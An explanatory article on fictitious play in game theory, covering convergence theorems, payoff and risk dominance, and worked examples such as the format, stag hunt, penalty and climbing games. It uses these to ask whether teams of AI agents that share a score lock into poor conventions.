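# Does fictitious play predict whether teams of AI agents lock into poor conventions?

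## Fictitious play and games with a shared payoff

Fictitious play is a learning rule from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player who follows the rule tracks how often the other players have taken each action, expects them to continue in the same proportions, and takes the action that does best against that forecast. George W. Brown published the rule under this name in 1951. Later theorists proved that in games where every player receives the same payoff, the forecasts approach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Teams of AI agents that work for a single score resemble players in such games, so the theory might predict how they behave.

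For example, two coding agents might build a data pipeline together, with one writing the records and the other reading them. At the start of each job, each agent chooses a file format, JSON or CSV, without seeing its partner's choice. A test suite then gives the pair one score. If both chose JSON, the score is 2. If both chose CSV, the pipeline runs but drops some nested fields, and the score is 1. If they chose differently, nothing runs and the score is 0. The agents keep notes from job to job. Will they settle on one format, and will it be JSON?

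### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

In a payoff matrix, agent 1 picks the row, agent 2 picks the column, and each cell lists agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2: JSON | Agent 2: CSV |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: JSON | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: CSV | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action that maximises its expected payoff, given what it believes the other agent will do. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 will choose JSON with probability p. The expected payoff is then 2p for JSON and 1 − p for CSV, so JSON is the best response whenever p is above one third. JSON can therefore be the best response even when agent 1 thinks agent 2 is more likely to choose CSV, because a match on JSON has twice the payoff of a match on CSV.

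A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice from which no player gains by changing alone. It is pure if no player randomises and mixed otherwise. The format game has two pure equilibria, one with both agents on JSON and one with both on CSV. CSV qualifies even though both agents would prefer JSON, because an agent that left CSV by itself would lower its score from 1 to 0. Both pure equilibria are also strict, meaning that changing alone always lowers the player's score. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses JSON with probability one third. Either action then earns two thirds of a point on average, so neither agent can gain by changing its odds. Ozdaglar (2010) notes in *Evolution and Learning in Games* that a strict equilibrium is always pure. An agent that randomises must be indifferent between its actions, so it would lose nothing by switching.

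The format game is an identical-interest game, one in which every player receives the same payoff from each joint action. *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) uses the term more broadly, to include any game whose best responses, against every mixture the other players might play, match those of a game with identical payoffs. This difference determines whether the stag hunt, described later, counts as an identical-interest game.

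In a potential game the payoffs may differ from player to player, but one function of the joint action, the potential P, records every player's gain or loss from changing action alone. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the condition is

u₁(a′, b) − u₁(a, b) = P(a′, b) − P(a, b)

u₂(a, b′) − u₂(a, b) = P(a, b′) − P(a, b)

for all actions a and a′ of player 1 and all actions b and b′ of player 2. When the payoffs are identical, the common payoff is itself a potential. For a case where they are not, suppose that CSV costs agent 2 fewer tokens, and that agent 2 earns a private half point whenever it chooses CSV:

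| | Agent 2: JSON | Agent 2: CSV |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: JSON | 2, 2 (P = 2) | 0, 0.5 (P = 0.5) |
| Agent 1: CSV | 0, 0 (P = 0) | 1, 1.5 (P = 1.5) |

If agent 2 moves from JSON to CSV while agent 1 stays on JSON, agent 2's payoff drops from 2 to 0.5, and P drops by the same 1.5. If agent 1 moves from CSV to JSON while agent 2 stays on CSV, agent 1's payoff drops from 1 to 0, and P drops from 1.5 to 0.5. In the other two moves, P and the moving agent's payoff also change by the same amount. Agents that improve their payoffs one at a time therefore raise P until no single move can raise it further, at which point they are at a pure equilibrium. This may be only a local maximum of P. When both agents use CSV, P is 1.5 and any single move lowers it, although P is 2 when both use JSON. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) describes a weaker version, the ordinal potential game,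 which requires only that P and the moving player's payoff change in the same direction.

### The rule, step by step

In a two-player game, fictitious play runs as follows.

1. Each agent starts with a count for each of its partner's actions.
2. It divides each count by the total. The resulting shares are its belief about the partner.
3. It plays a best response to that belief.
4. It sees what the partner did, adds one to that action's count, and goes back to step 2.

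The starting counts represent any leaning an agent has before the first round. *Learning in Games* (Ozdaglar, 2005) calls them "false counts" because they don't come from real rounds. Their influence shrinks as the agent plays more rounds, and its beliefs approach the empirical frequencies, the share of past rounds in which the partner chose each action. Each new observation also changes the beliefs less. After t observations, the next one has a weight of 1/(t + 1), so the hundredth has a fiftieth of the weight of the second.

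In the run below, agent 1 starts with false counts of 1 for JSON and 2.5 for CSV, and agent 2 starts with 1 and 1.5. The half counts prevent ties. Each belief is an agent's estimate, before the round, of the probability that its partner will choose JSON.

| Round | Agent 1's counts (JSON, CSV) | Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's counts (JSON, CSV) | Agent 2's belief | Choices (agent 1, agent 2) | Score |
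|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2.5 | 0.29 | 1, 1.5 | 0.40 | CSV, JSON | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2.5 | 0.44 | 1, 2.5 | 0.29 | JSON, CSV | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3.5 | 0.36 | 2, 2.5 | 0.44 | JSON, JSON | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 3.5 | 0.46 | 3, 2.5 | 0.55 | JSON, JSON | 2 |
| 5 | 4, 3.5 | 0.53 | 4, 2.5 | 0.62 | JSON, JSON | 2 |
| 6 | 5, 3.5 | 0.59 | 5, 2.5 | 0.67 | JSON, JSON | 2 |

In round 1, agent 1's belief is under one third, so it picks CSV, while agent 2's is over one third, so it picks JSON. Each then sees the other choose the format it did not pick. This moves both beliefs across the one-third threshold, so the agents swap formats and fail to match again. After the second mismatch, both beliefs are above one third and both agents choose JSON. Every round from then on adds to the JSON counts.

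The pair will stay there, because fictitious play never leaves a strict equilibrium once the players have played it. Ozdaglar's 2005 notes contain a short proof. An agent's next belief is a weighted average of its present belief and the action it has just seen its partner take. The agent's own action was a best response to its present belief, and at a strict equilibrium it is the only best response to the partner's action, so it is also the only best response to the average. The proof does not depend on how high the equilibrium's payoff is.

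An agent that plays this way doesn't need to know its partner's payoffs, only the partner's past actions. It is myopic, meaning that it maximises its payoff in the present round without considering how its choice will affect the partner's later choices. It also assumes that the partner is stationary, drawing its actions from one fixed distribution. Ozdaglar remarks that this assumption is incorrect, since the partner is learning too. In round 2 of the table, for example, agent 1 moves towards a partner that has already moved away.

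That near miss depends on the two agents choosing at the same time. Nearly all modern authors use this simultaneous version, but Berger found that in Brown's original texts the players take turns, so the second player's counts already include the first player's latest move. If the agents took turns, starting from the same false counts, agent 2 would see agent 1 choose CSV before making its own first choice. Its belief would fall to 0.29 and it would also choose CSV, so the pair would match on the worse format in round 1.

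### From a method of calculation to a model of learning

Brown wanted a way to compute the solutions of games. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a solution gives each player a mixed strategy that secures the best result the player can guarantee. Computing a solution for a large matrix took a lot of work at the time. In *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, Brown (1949) notes that the number of steps in the known iterative methods seemed to grow faster than the matrix's dimensions, and offers a scheme in which the work per step grows only in proportion to them. He describes a statistician who knows no game theory and who, at each turn, plays whatever is best against the opponent's past play. If two such statisticians play each other for long enough, the frequencies of their moves should approximate the solution. The play was fictitious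 because it was all calculated on a worksheet or by a machine.

Brown's concerns were practical. He attached a worksheet of 25 steps for a matrix of four rows and three columns, and passed on an estimate that Harvard's Mark III computer could carry out 1,000 steps for a 40-by-40 matrix in under an hour. His *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), a RAND memorandum, also covers difference equations meant for digital computation. Brown had experience with the method but little proof that it converged. Julia Robinson supplied that proof for zero-sum games in 1951, in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. According to Berger, theorists hoped for a while that the players' beliefs would always converge to equilibrium, until Lloyd Shapley constructed a game with three actions per player in which they do not.

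Economists began to treat the rule as a model of learning because they wanted to explain how players could come to hold the correct beliefs about one another that a Nash equilibrium requires. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) used models similar to fictitious play to explore whether people could learn these beliefs by playing a game repeatedly. Such models need a reason for each agent to treat its opponents' behaviour as given. According to Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), the earlier work appealed to a large population whose members meet at random and see only the outcomes of their own matches. In such a population, an agent's choice today barely affects whoever it meets tomorrow. But two coding agents that share a repository for a month learn mostly from each other, so the usual argument for expecting the rule to describe agents' behaviour is weaker for a small, fixed team. The rule may still describe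 what they do. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports that it captures the choices of language-model agents well in one coordination game.

The change of purpose also changed what counts as success. Someone using fictitious play to compute a solution needs only how often each action was played and can discard the individual rounds, whereas a team is scored on every round.

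### Conventions, good and safe

When two agents keep choosing JSON because each expects the other to, they have a convention. In the standard account, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969 and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. Conventions are arbitrary in the sense that the group could have settled on a different one. For example, some groups greet each other by shaking hands, some by bowing and some by kissing on the cheek, and any of these works so long as the group settles on one. In the terms above, a convention is a pure equilibrium that a group keeps playing because each member expects the others to.

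Even arbitrary conventions can differ in quality. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) study pairs of trained agents that receive the same reward, and they define a convention as a set of strategies that work well with one another. To find the conventions in a population, they pair every agent with every other and record the joint reward. This gives a payoff matrix whose rows and columns are whole strategies rather than single actions. They stress that some conventions can yield much higher rewards than others. They also criticise a common way of training agents for teamwork, which uses partners that each follow one fixed convention, because the resulting agent defers to its partner's convention even when it is poor.

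Game theorists compare equilibria on two scales, which give different rankings in a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
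| Hunter 1: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Stag is payoff-dominant because it gives every player the highest payoff. Hare is risk-dominant because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either has an expected payoff of 3 from hare and only 2 from stag. Stag is the unique best response only when a hunter is more than three-quarters sure that the other will hunt stag.

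The stag hunt is an identical-interest game in Monderer and Shapley's wider sense, even though the hunters' payoffs differ when they fail to match. It qualifies because it has a potential that both players could receive as a common payoff without changing any best response. The potential equals 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. It is therefore highest when both hunt hare, although the hunters' actual payoffs are higher when both hunt stag.

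The result changes if the payoff is literally shared, so that each hunter receives the total the two bring home. That total is 8 when both hunt stag, 6 when both hunt hare and 3 when they choose differently. Against a partner equally likely to choose either, stag now averages 5.5 and hare 4.5, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In every symmetric game with two agents, two actions and one common score, the payoff-dominant action is also risk-dominant. A mismatch gives the same score whichever agent takes which action, so it cancels and the comparison depends only on the two matched scores. A team in such a game can still settle on the poorer convention, but only if its starting beliefs favor it. With more agents or more actions, the mismatch scores may not cancel.

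### Three ways a run can end

Asking only whether a team "converges" groups together outcomes with very different scores. The pair in the table above settled on the best convention and earned 8 points in six rounds. If agent 1's false count for CSV is raised from 2.5 to 4.5 and nothing else changes, the agents still miss in round 1, but agent 1's belief in JSON rises only to 0.31. That is just below the one third it needs to switch, so it stays with CSV. Agent 2 has seen CSV and moves to it. They match in round 2 and score 1, and because both choosing CSV is a strict equilibrium, they match on CSV in every later round. This pair has settled on a worse convention, earning 5 points in six rounds and falling another point behind the first pair in each later round.

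Two agents can also fail to match forever. If JSON and CSV are equally good, either match scores 1 and the dividing line is one half. If agent 1 starts with counts of 1 for JSON and 1.5 for CSV, and agent 2 starts with 1.5 and 1, then agent 1 picks CSV and agent 2 picks JSON. After each agent adds the other's action to its counts, its smaller count becomes the larger one, so both agents switch formats. This repeats every round. Their beliefs converge to one half, which is the game's mixed equilibrium, but they score 0 in every round, whereas two agents choosing by independent coin tosses would match half the time.

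This process has converged by the usual test, which depends only on beliefs. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* cites an example from Fudenberg and Kreps to argue that this test is wrong for coordination games. In general terms, *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) makes the same distinction between averages that approach an equilibrium and round-by-round strategies that approach one.

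Endless miscoordination requires narrow conditions, though. It cannot last in the original format game, where JSON scores 2. While the agents keep missing, one is on JSON whenever the other is on CSV, so their two beliefs about JSON eventually add up to nearly 1. The agent on CSV has a belief below one third, so its partner's is near two thirds or higher. Further misses raise the lower belief past one third while the higher one is still well above it, and then both choose JSON. Taking turns also breaks the deadlock, even when the formats are equally good, because agent 2 would see CSV before choosing and would choose it too. At least with two agents and two formats, this rule is therefore much less likely to produce a team that never matches than one that matches on the wrong format.

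The theory can be applied to teams of AI agents in three ways. One reading is that convergence makes a team predictable, since agents with a shared payoff will settle at an equilibrium that an observer can identify in advance. Another is that convergence is the problem, because once a team settles on a poor convention, no member has a reason to leave it. A third is that the theorems have little bearing on such teams, because they cover players with a fixed rule and a fixed game, whereas the models, prompts and tasks of real agents keep changing.

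## The case that convergence makes a team predictable

The case for predictability is that when learning agents share a payoff, an analyst can forecast what the team will end up doing without knowing most of the details of what each agent expected at the start, what it then saw, and in what order. If each agent best-responds to the record of its partners' play, the agents' beliefs must approach an equilibrium. The equilibria depend only on the payoffs, so the analyst can list them before the first round.

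The list of equilibria where a team might settle can be short. Suppose two agents choose among ten file formats, a match on each format earns a different positive score, and every mismatch earns zero. Of the 100 joint choices, only the ten matches are pure equilibria, so testing the pipeline in every condition where it might settle would mean testing ten cases. The game also has 1,013 mixed equilibria, one for every set of two or more formats, and ruling these out would make the case for predictability much stronger. Which equilibrium the team reaches still depends on the starting counts, but an analyst who knew those could simulate the play, since the rule is deterministic except when there are ties.

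Part of the claim still holds when agents follow the rule only loosely. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, let an agent form its beliefs in any way that eventually gives almost no weight to actions its partners have stopped taking. For example, it can look only at the last round or weight recent rounds more heavily. They also let the agent take actions slightly worse than its best response, as long as the shortfall shrinks to zero. If any number of such agents end up repeating one joint action forever, it must be a Nash equilibrium, because each agent becomes nearly certain of what the others will do and would eventually switch to a better action if it had one.

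This holds for any payoffs, but it doesn't establish whether the agents will settle at all, which depends on the type of game.

### Which games guarantee convergence

In 1951 Robinson proved that beliefs converge in zero-sum games, and in 1961 Miyasawa proved the same for games with two players and two actions each. In 1964 Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which beliefs do not converge. The version below has the same structure.

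| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Centre | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium has each player choosing each action a third of the time. Suppose play starts at Top and Middle. The column player is getting 2 and could get 3 from Right, so it eventually moves there. The row player then gets 2 and eventually moves to Centre to get 3. The column player next switches to Left, and play continues in this way through all six cells with nonzero payoffs. The players stay in each cell longer than in the last, because the longer their record of past play, the more rounds it takes to change their best response. The frequencies of their actions never settle.

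Monderer and Sela (1997), in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions*, give a short proof that beliefs cannot approach the equilibrium here. It relies on what they call the improvement principle: in a two-player game without ties, a player who switches actions always switches to one that does better against the partner's latest action. This holds because the old action was best before the latest observation and the new one is best after it, so that observation must have favored the new action.

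Suppose the row player also has a fourth action that always pays 1.8. The row player never takes it, because in every cell of the cycle it gets at least 2 against the column player's latest action. Adding the fourth action therefore doesn't change the run. But if the column player's frequencies approached one third each, the three original actions would each be worth about 1.67 to the row player, and it would have to switch to the fourth action. So the frequencies cannot approach one third each.

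The cycle continues because each player's improvement makes the other worse off. This cannot happen when all players share the same payoff, and Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that beliefs in such games always converge to equilibrium, for any number of players and actions. Their work also explains Miyasawa's result. Except for games with certain ties, every two-by-two game has the same best responses as either a zero-sum game or a game with identical payoffs, so the convergence theorem for one of those two classes applies. Miyasawa assumed a particular rule for breaking ties, and Monderer and Sela had already found a two-by-two game in which beliefs can fail to converge without it.

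A common wish to coordinate is no substitute for the shared payoff. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, imagine two groups of academics who repeatedly announce a doctrine, A, B or C, each with two versions. If they announce the same version, each group earns 24. If they announce different versions of one doctrine, each earns 6. If they announce different doctrines, the group with the winning doctrine earns 18 and the other earns nothing. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

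Both groups do best when they match, yet from some starting points they never do. While they choose different versions of A, every two rounds add 36 points to each group's tally for B and only 30 to its tally for A. Eventually both groups switch to B in the same round, but they again choose different versions. The same thing then happens with C, and then with A again. The first three of these mismatched stretches last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before. Foster and Young call the example delicate, because it would fail if the payoffs changed slightly, and a single accidental match would end the mismatches for good. Still, it shows that Monderer and Shapley's theorem requires more than a shared preference for matching.

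### Why the beliefs approach equilibrium

Castiglione and Arslan (2025), in *Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information*, adapt Monderer and Shapley's proof to a wider class of games. For two agents, the central step takes a few lines of algebra.

Let x be the frequencies with which agent 1 has taken each action, which are also agent 2's belief about agent 1, and let y be the same for agent 2. Let U(x, y) be the expected common score if agent 1 drew its action from x and agent 2 independently drew its action from y. After t observations, agent 1 takes a best response a to y, and agent 2 takes a best response b to x. Each belief then moves a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the action just taken:

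x′ = x + (a − x)/(t + 1)

y′ = y + (b − y)/(t + 1)

Because U is linear in x when y is fixed, and in y when x is fixed, the score at the beliefs changes by

U(x′, y′) − U(x, y) = (G₁ + G₂)/(t + 1) + E/(t + 1)²

Here G₁ = U(a, y) − U(x, y) is what agent 1 gains by best-responding instead of drawing from its own past frequencies, and G₂ = U(x, b) − U(x, y) is the same gain for agent 2. Neither can be negative. E corrects for both agents moving at once. It can be positive or negative, but if all scores lie between 0 and M, it always lies between −2M and 2M.

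Suppose JSON scores 2 and CSV scores 1 in the format game, and each agent has counts of 4 for JSON and 5 for CSV. Each agent then believes the other will choose JSON with probability 0.444, and the score at the beliefs is 0.704. JSON has an expected score of 0.889, so each agent gains 0.185 by choosing it. Both agents choose JSON, which raises both beliefs to 0.5 and the score at the beliefs to 0.750. Of this 0.046 increase, 0.037 is a tenth of the summed gains, and the other 0.009 is the correction.

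The total of the changes over all rounds has a limit, because the score at the beliefs can never exceed the best score in the game. The corrections also have a finite total, because 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to less than 1. The gains, each divided by t + 1, must therefore have a finite total too. But 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, so the gains cannot stay above 0.01, or any other positive number, forever.

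Gains above any fixed size also cannot keep recurring. Late in a run, beliefs move so slowly that a gain of 0.01 at round t would take a number of rounds proportional to t to halve. During those rounds it would add at least a fixed amount to the total, however late it came, and a finite total can include only finitely many such additions. The gains therefore shrink to zero. When neither agent can gain by best-responding, the beliefs are at a Nash equilibrium.

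With more agents, the formula has more correction terms, all of order 1/t² or smaller. In a potential game whose payoffs differ between players, the potential replaces the common score as the quantity that tends to rise. The theorem shows only that beliefs approach the set of equilibria. When the equilibria are separate points, as in the format game, the steps eventually become too small to carry beliefs from one to another, so beliefs approach a single equilibrium.

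### When beliefs converge and play does not

The main objection to this theorem is that it is about U, the score the agents would earn if each drew its actions independently from its past frequencies. Fictitious players don't choose their actions that way, so their real score can be very different.

In the extreme case, an example from Fudenberg and Kreps, both formats score 1 and the agents choose different formats in every round. The table shows the run in which agent 1 starts with counts of 1 for JSON and 1.5 for CSV, and agent 2 starts with 1.5 for JSON and 1 for CSV.

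| Round | Agent 1's belief in JSON | Agent 2's belief in JSON | Score at the beliefs | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.480 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.490 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.494 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.499 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0 |

Every step of the proof holds. The score at the beliefs rises in every round, and the gains vanish. But an analyst who used the mixed equilibrium as a forecast would expect the pair to match half the time.

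Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that real players would overlook such a regular pattern. In their version, each player prefers a different match, and using an irrational number as a starting count rules out ties. The players soon fall into a repeating cycle in which both insist on their favourite for two rounds and give way in the third. The frequencies approach two thirds and one third, as in the mixed equilibrium, but both players earn nothing.

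They then add a third player who must predict what the other two will do together. In the format game, this could be an agent deciding whether to start a job that needs a working pipeline. It expects a match half the time if it multiplies the two agents' separate frequencies, but never if it uses their joint record. Monderer and Shapley's theorem covers agents that multiply, which is the worse way to forecast here.

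If the agents match even once, they will keep matching, because agents using fictitious play never leave a strict equilibrium. The optimist therefore needs to show that they will match at least once.

In *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Sela and Herreiner study pure coordination games, in which every mismatch pays zero. They prove that in almost every such game with two players and two actions, players who remember every round and break ties at random will, with probability one, match in every round after some point, whatever they believed at the start.

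The proof answers the objection with Monderer and Shapley's theorem. If the agents never match, agent 1's frequency of JSON and agent 2's frequency of CSV must approach each other. By the theorem, the first must also approach one third and the second two thirds, which are their values in the mixed equilibrium when JSON scores 2 and CSV scores 1. The frequencies can't approach each other and also approach different values, so the agents must match at some point.

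The argument fails only if the two numbers are equal. When the agents receive one common score, that happens only if both conventions have exactly the same score. Even when the argument holds, the agents can take a long time to match. If JSON scored 2 and CSV 1.99, the pair in the table would choose different formats for nearly 200 rounds before their first match.

Sela and Herreiner add that even with equal conventions, agents can keep missing forever only if some beliefs or payoffs are irrational numbers. That is too strong, since the run in the table has only rational ones, and its half counts keep each agent's two totals from ever being equal. Their reasoning does work for whole-number counts and equal formats. The two totals then become equal after some miss, and both agents choose at random, with an even chance of matching. If they miss again, another tie soon follows.

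The result extends to any number of formats. When a mismatch has zero payoff, seeing a partner use a format makes only that format more attractive. After a miss, each agent stays where it is or moves to the format its partner just used, so the pair never tries a third. In the game with ten formats of different value, this rules out all 1,013 mixed equilibria as outcomes, and play ends at one of the ten matches with probability one.

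Many shared tasks are not this simple, because some mismatches are worse than others. For these tasks, the results are strongest when agents take turns. Berger proved that under Brown's original alternating rule, play itself reaches a pure equilibrium in every two-player ordinal potential game without ties. A player who switches is responding to its partner's current action, so each switch raises the potential, and play settles when no switch can raise it further. Berger conjectured that simultaneous players also reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all such games, but could not prove it, because when both players switch in the same round, each may be responding to an action the other has just abandoned.

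A version of fictitious play in which beliefs change continuously rather than in steps also supports this case. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, build on a proof that in almost every potential game, this version reaches a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. Some starting points lead to a mixed equilibrium, but together they have zero volume, so beliefs picked at random would miss them. Once beliefs are close to a pure equilibrium in these games, each player's only best response is the equilibrium action, and beliefs then move straight towards the equilibrium.

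Play can also converge when agents sometimes choose at random. Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, study players who take each action with a probability proportional to exp(V/λ), where V is the action's expected payoff and λ sets the amount of noise. In almost every potential game with two actions per player, if λ is small enough, the frequencies of the players' actions approach a point near a pure equilibrium with probability one.

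In the format game with λ at 0.25, there is one such point near each convention. Agents that settle near JSON choose CSV about 0.03% of the time, and agents that settle near CSV choose JSON about 2.4% of the time. So the analyst's list still has two entries, each with a small, calculable rate of slips. As long as the agents keep the whole record, each slip counts for less as the record grows, so slips do not move the team off its convention in the long run.

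### Changing states and hidden information

In all these results, the agents play one fixed game, and each chooses once per round. Two extensions relax this, but both need further assumptions.

Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, study stochastic games, in which the agents' actions affect both the present score and the state in which they play the next round. Two coding agents might work in a repository that is sometimes clean and sometimes has a backlog of failed jobs, for instance. Each agent keeps separate counts for each state s, along with a running estimate u(s) of what play from that state is worth. When the team is in state s, each agent best-responds as if a joint action a earned

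(1 − δ) r(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

Here r is the immediate score, P is the probability that the next state is s′, the sum runs over all states, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future.

Suppose δ is 0.9, and the agents currently value a clean repository at 1.8 and a backlog at 0.5. From a clean repository, a match on JSON scores 2 immediately but leaves a backlog half the time, while a match on CSV scores 1 and always leaves the repository clean. The formula gives 1.24 for JSON and 1.72 for CSV, so CSV is now the better convention. These agents plan ahead about the task but ignore how their actions will change what their partners learn.

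Monderer and Shapley's proof does not carry over directly because it requires a score that is linear in each agent's frequencies. The long-run score is not linear, since an agent that changes its action in one state also changes how often the team returns to that state. Baudin and Laraki solve this by holding the estimates u fixed within each round, which makes that round's game linear. They show that the score at the beliefs can fall only through errors of order 1/n² after n rounds. The estimates therefore converge, and the frequencies approach the set of stationary equilibria, in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state.

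The theorem assumes the agents see the state and one another's actions, and know the scores and the transition probabilities. It also assumes that every state remains reachable from every other, whatever the agents do. A team that could permanently delete its repository would break this last condition, because the agents could not return to earlier states and so could not go on learning about them.

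Castiglione and Arslan consider games in which players move in sequence and may not see everything that came before. For example, one agent might choose a file format, and a second might then choose a parser with or without knowing the format. The agents count the moves made at each information set, which is a set of situations that the player about to move cannot tell apart. When an agent moves, it picks the action that would be best if all other moves, including its own later ones, followed their past frequencies.

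However, agents see only the moves that someone makes, so if the writer always chooses JSON, nobody learns what the reader would do with a CSV file. Castiglione and Arslan prove that the frequencies still approach equilibrium when all players share the same payoff, provided that the possible gain at an information set never grows in a round that doesn't reach it. This condition always holds when every player can see all earlier moves, and it holds in some games with hidden moves. The theorem also requires that players never forget what they knew and that nothing in the game happens by chance, so it doesn't cover a team whose test suite sometimes fails at random.

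Their other result is about play itself and holds without the proviso about bypassed information sets. They give the agents inertia, meaning that an agent whose previous move is no longer its best response still repeats it with some fixed probability. They also give each new observation a fixed weight, so older ones count for less over time. Under these conditions, the team settles with probability one on a single sequence of moves and repeats it forever.

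Inertia can end the repeated misses because it lets one agent switch while the other stays put. When two agents are about to swap formats and each has an even chance of staying put, there is an even chance that only one of them moves, and then they match. The theorem requires every possible sequence of moves to end in a different score. The format game doesn't meet this requirement because both of its mismatches score 0, but any small difference between those two scores would be enough to meet it.

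## The case that convergence holds a team to a poor convention

The theorems that make a team predictable don't guarantee it any minimum score. An analyst can correctly forecast that two agents in the format game will stay on CSV, even though in every round they earn half of what they could.

Poor conventions may not be rare when agents have more than two actions. Two agents in a game like this settle on the worse convention only if their starting beliefs favour it, but with a third action, they may do so without that initial leaning. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) presents two games with three actions per agent in which agents with no initial leaning end up well below the best score. Researchers still use both games as tests.

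### The penalty game

Suppose two agents maintain a database, and each must write to it in either the old layout or one of two new layouts, X and Y. If both choose the same new layout, the score is 10. If both keep the old one, it is 2. If only one keeps the old layout, nothing runs and the score is 0. If one chooses X and the other Y, they corrupt the data and the score is a penalty k, which is zero or negative. Each cell below gives the score both agents receive.

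| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: old | Agent 2: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: X | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1: old | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: Y | k | 0 | 10 |

An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose each of the three layouts expects to score (10 + k)/3 from either new layout and 2/3 from the old one, so the old layout is its best response when k is below −8. If k is −100, the expected score from a new layout is −30, and both agents keep the old one in round 1. Both keeping the old layout is a strict equilibrium, so they score 2 in every round when they could score 10.

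Their caution in round 1 is reasonable, since neither knows what the other will do. After a hundred rounds, each is almost certain that the other will keep the old layout, and the risk of corrupting the data has nearly vanished. But the agents still have no reason to switch, because a new layout is worth 0 against a partner that keeps the old one. They know that a better outcome exists, since fictitious players know the payoffs. Claus and Boutilier point out that even agents that had to learn the payoffs could realise they had settled on an inferior equilibrium.

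A larger penalty makes the old layout the best response to more starting beliefs. If all beliefs about the partner are equally likely, the old layout is the best response to about 5% of them when k is 0, 17% when k is −10, 52% when k is −25 and 85% when k is −100. When k is −100, an agent that thinks its partner has a 50% chance of choosing X will still keep the old layout if it gives Y more than about a 4% chance. At that penalty, two agents with independently drawn beliefs would both keep the old layout in round 1, and therefore in every later round, about 72% of the time.

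### The climbing game

The agents reach the poor convention immediately in the penalty game, but in the climbing game they reach it through a series of changes that each raise the score.

| | Agent 2: High | Agent 2: Middle | Agent 2: Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: High | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: Middle | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: Low | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two pure equilibria, High with High, with a payoff of 11, and Middle with Middle, with a payoff of 7. Suppose each agent starts as if it had already seen its partner take each action once, and keeps its current action if there is a tie. Agent 1 then expects −6.33 from High, −5.67 from Middle and 1.67 from Low. Agent 2 expects −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 from the same actions. Both choose Low, and play continues as follows.

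| Rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–23 | Low | Low | 5 |
| 24–173 | Middle | Low | 6 |
| 174 onwards | Middle | Middle | 7 |

If its partner plays Low, agent 1 gets 6 from Middle and only 5 from Low. But agent 1 initially gives some chance to its partner playing High, in which case Middle would get it −30, and it needs 23 rounds of evidence to outweigh that chance. Agent 2 then takes 150 rounds to follow, because its record still includes the rounds in which agent 1 chose Low.

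The team's score stops rising at 7. An agent that moved to High alone would take the score to −30, and each round on Middle makes High look worse to the other agent. If agent 1 switched to High in round 174 anyway and stayed there, agent 2 would need 505 rounds of evidence before it joined. The pair would score −30 in the first of those rounds and 0 in the rest, and would then need about 890 rounds at 11 to recover what it lost by leaving 7. Switching could be worthwhile for a team with a long future, but a fictitious player considers only the present round, so it will never make the switch.

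### Agents that must learn the payoffs

Most of Claus and Boutilier's paper is about agents that don't know the payoffs at first. These agents use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate Q of what each action earns. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent updates its estimate by

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the newest reward moves the estimate. An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions and ignores its partner. A joint-action learner keeps one for each pair of actions, counts its partner's past choices as in fictitious play, and combines the two into an expected score. Both kinds choose at random, with better-looking actions more likely, and the randomness fades over time.

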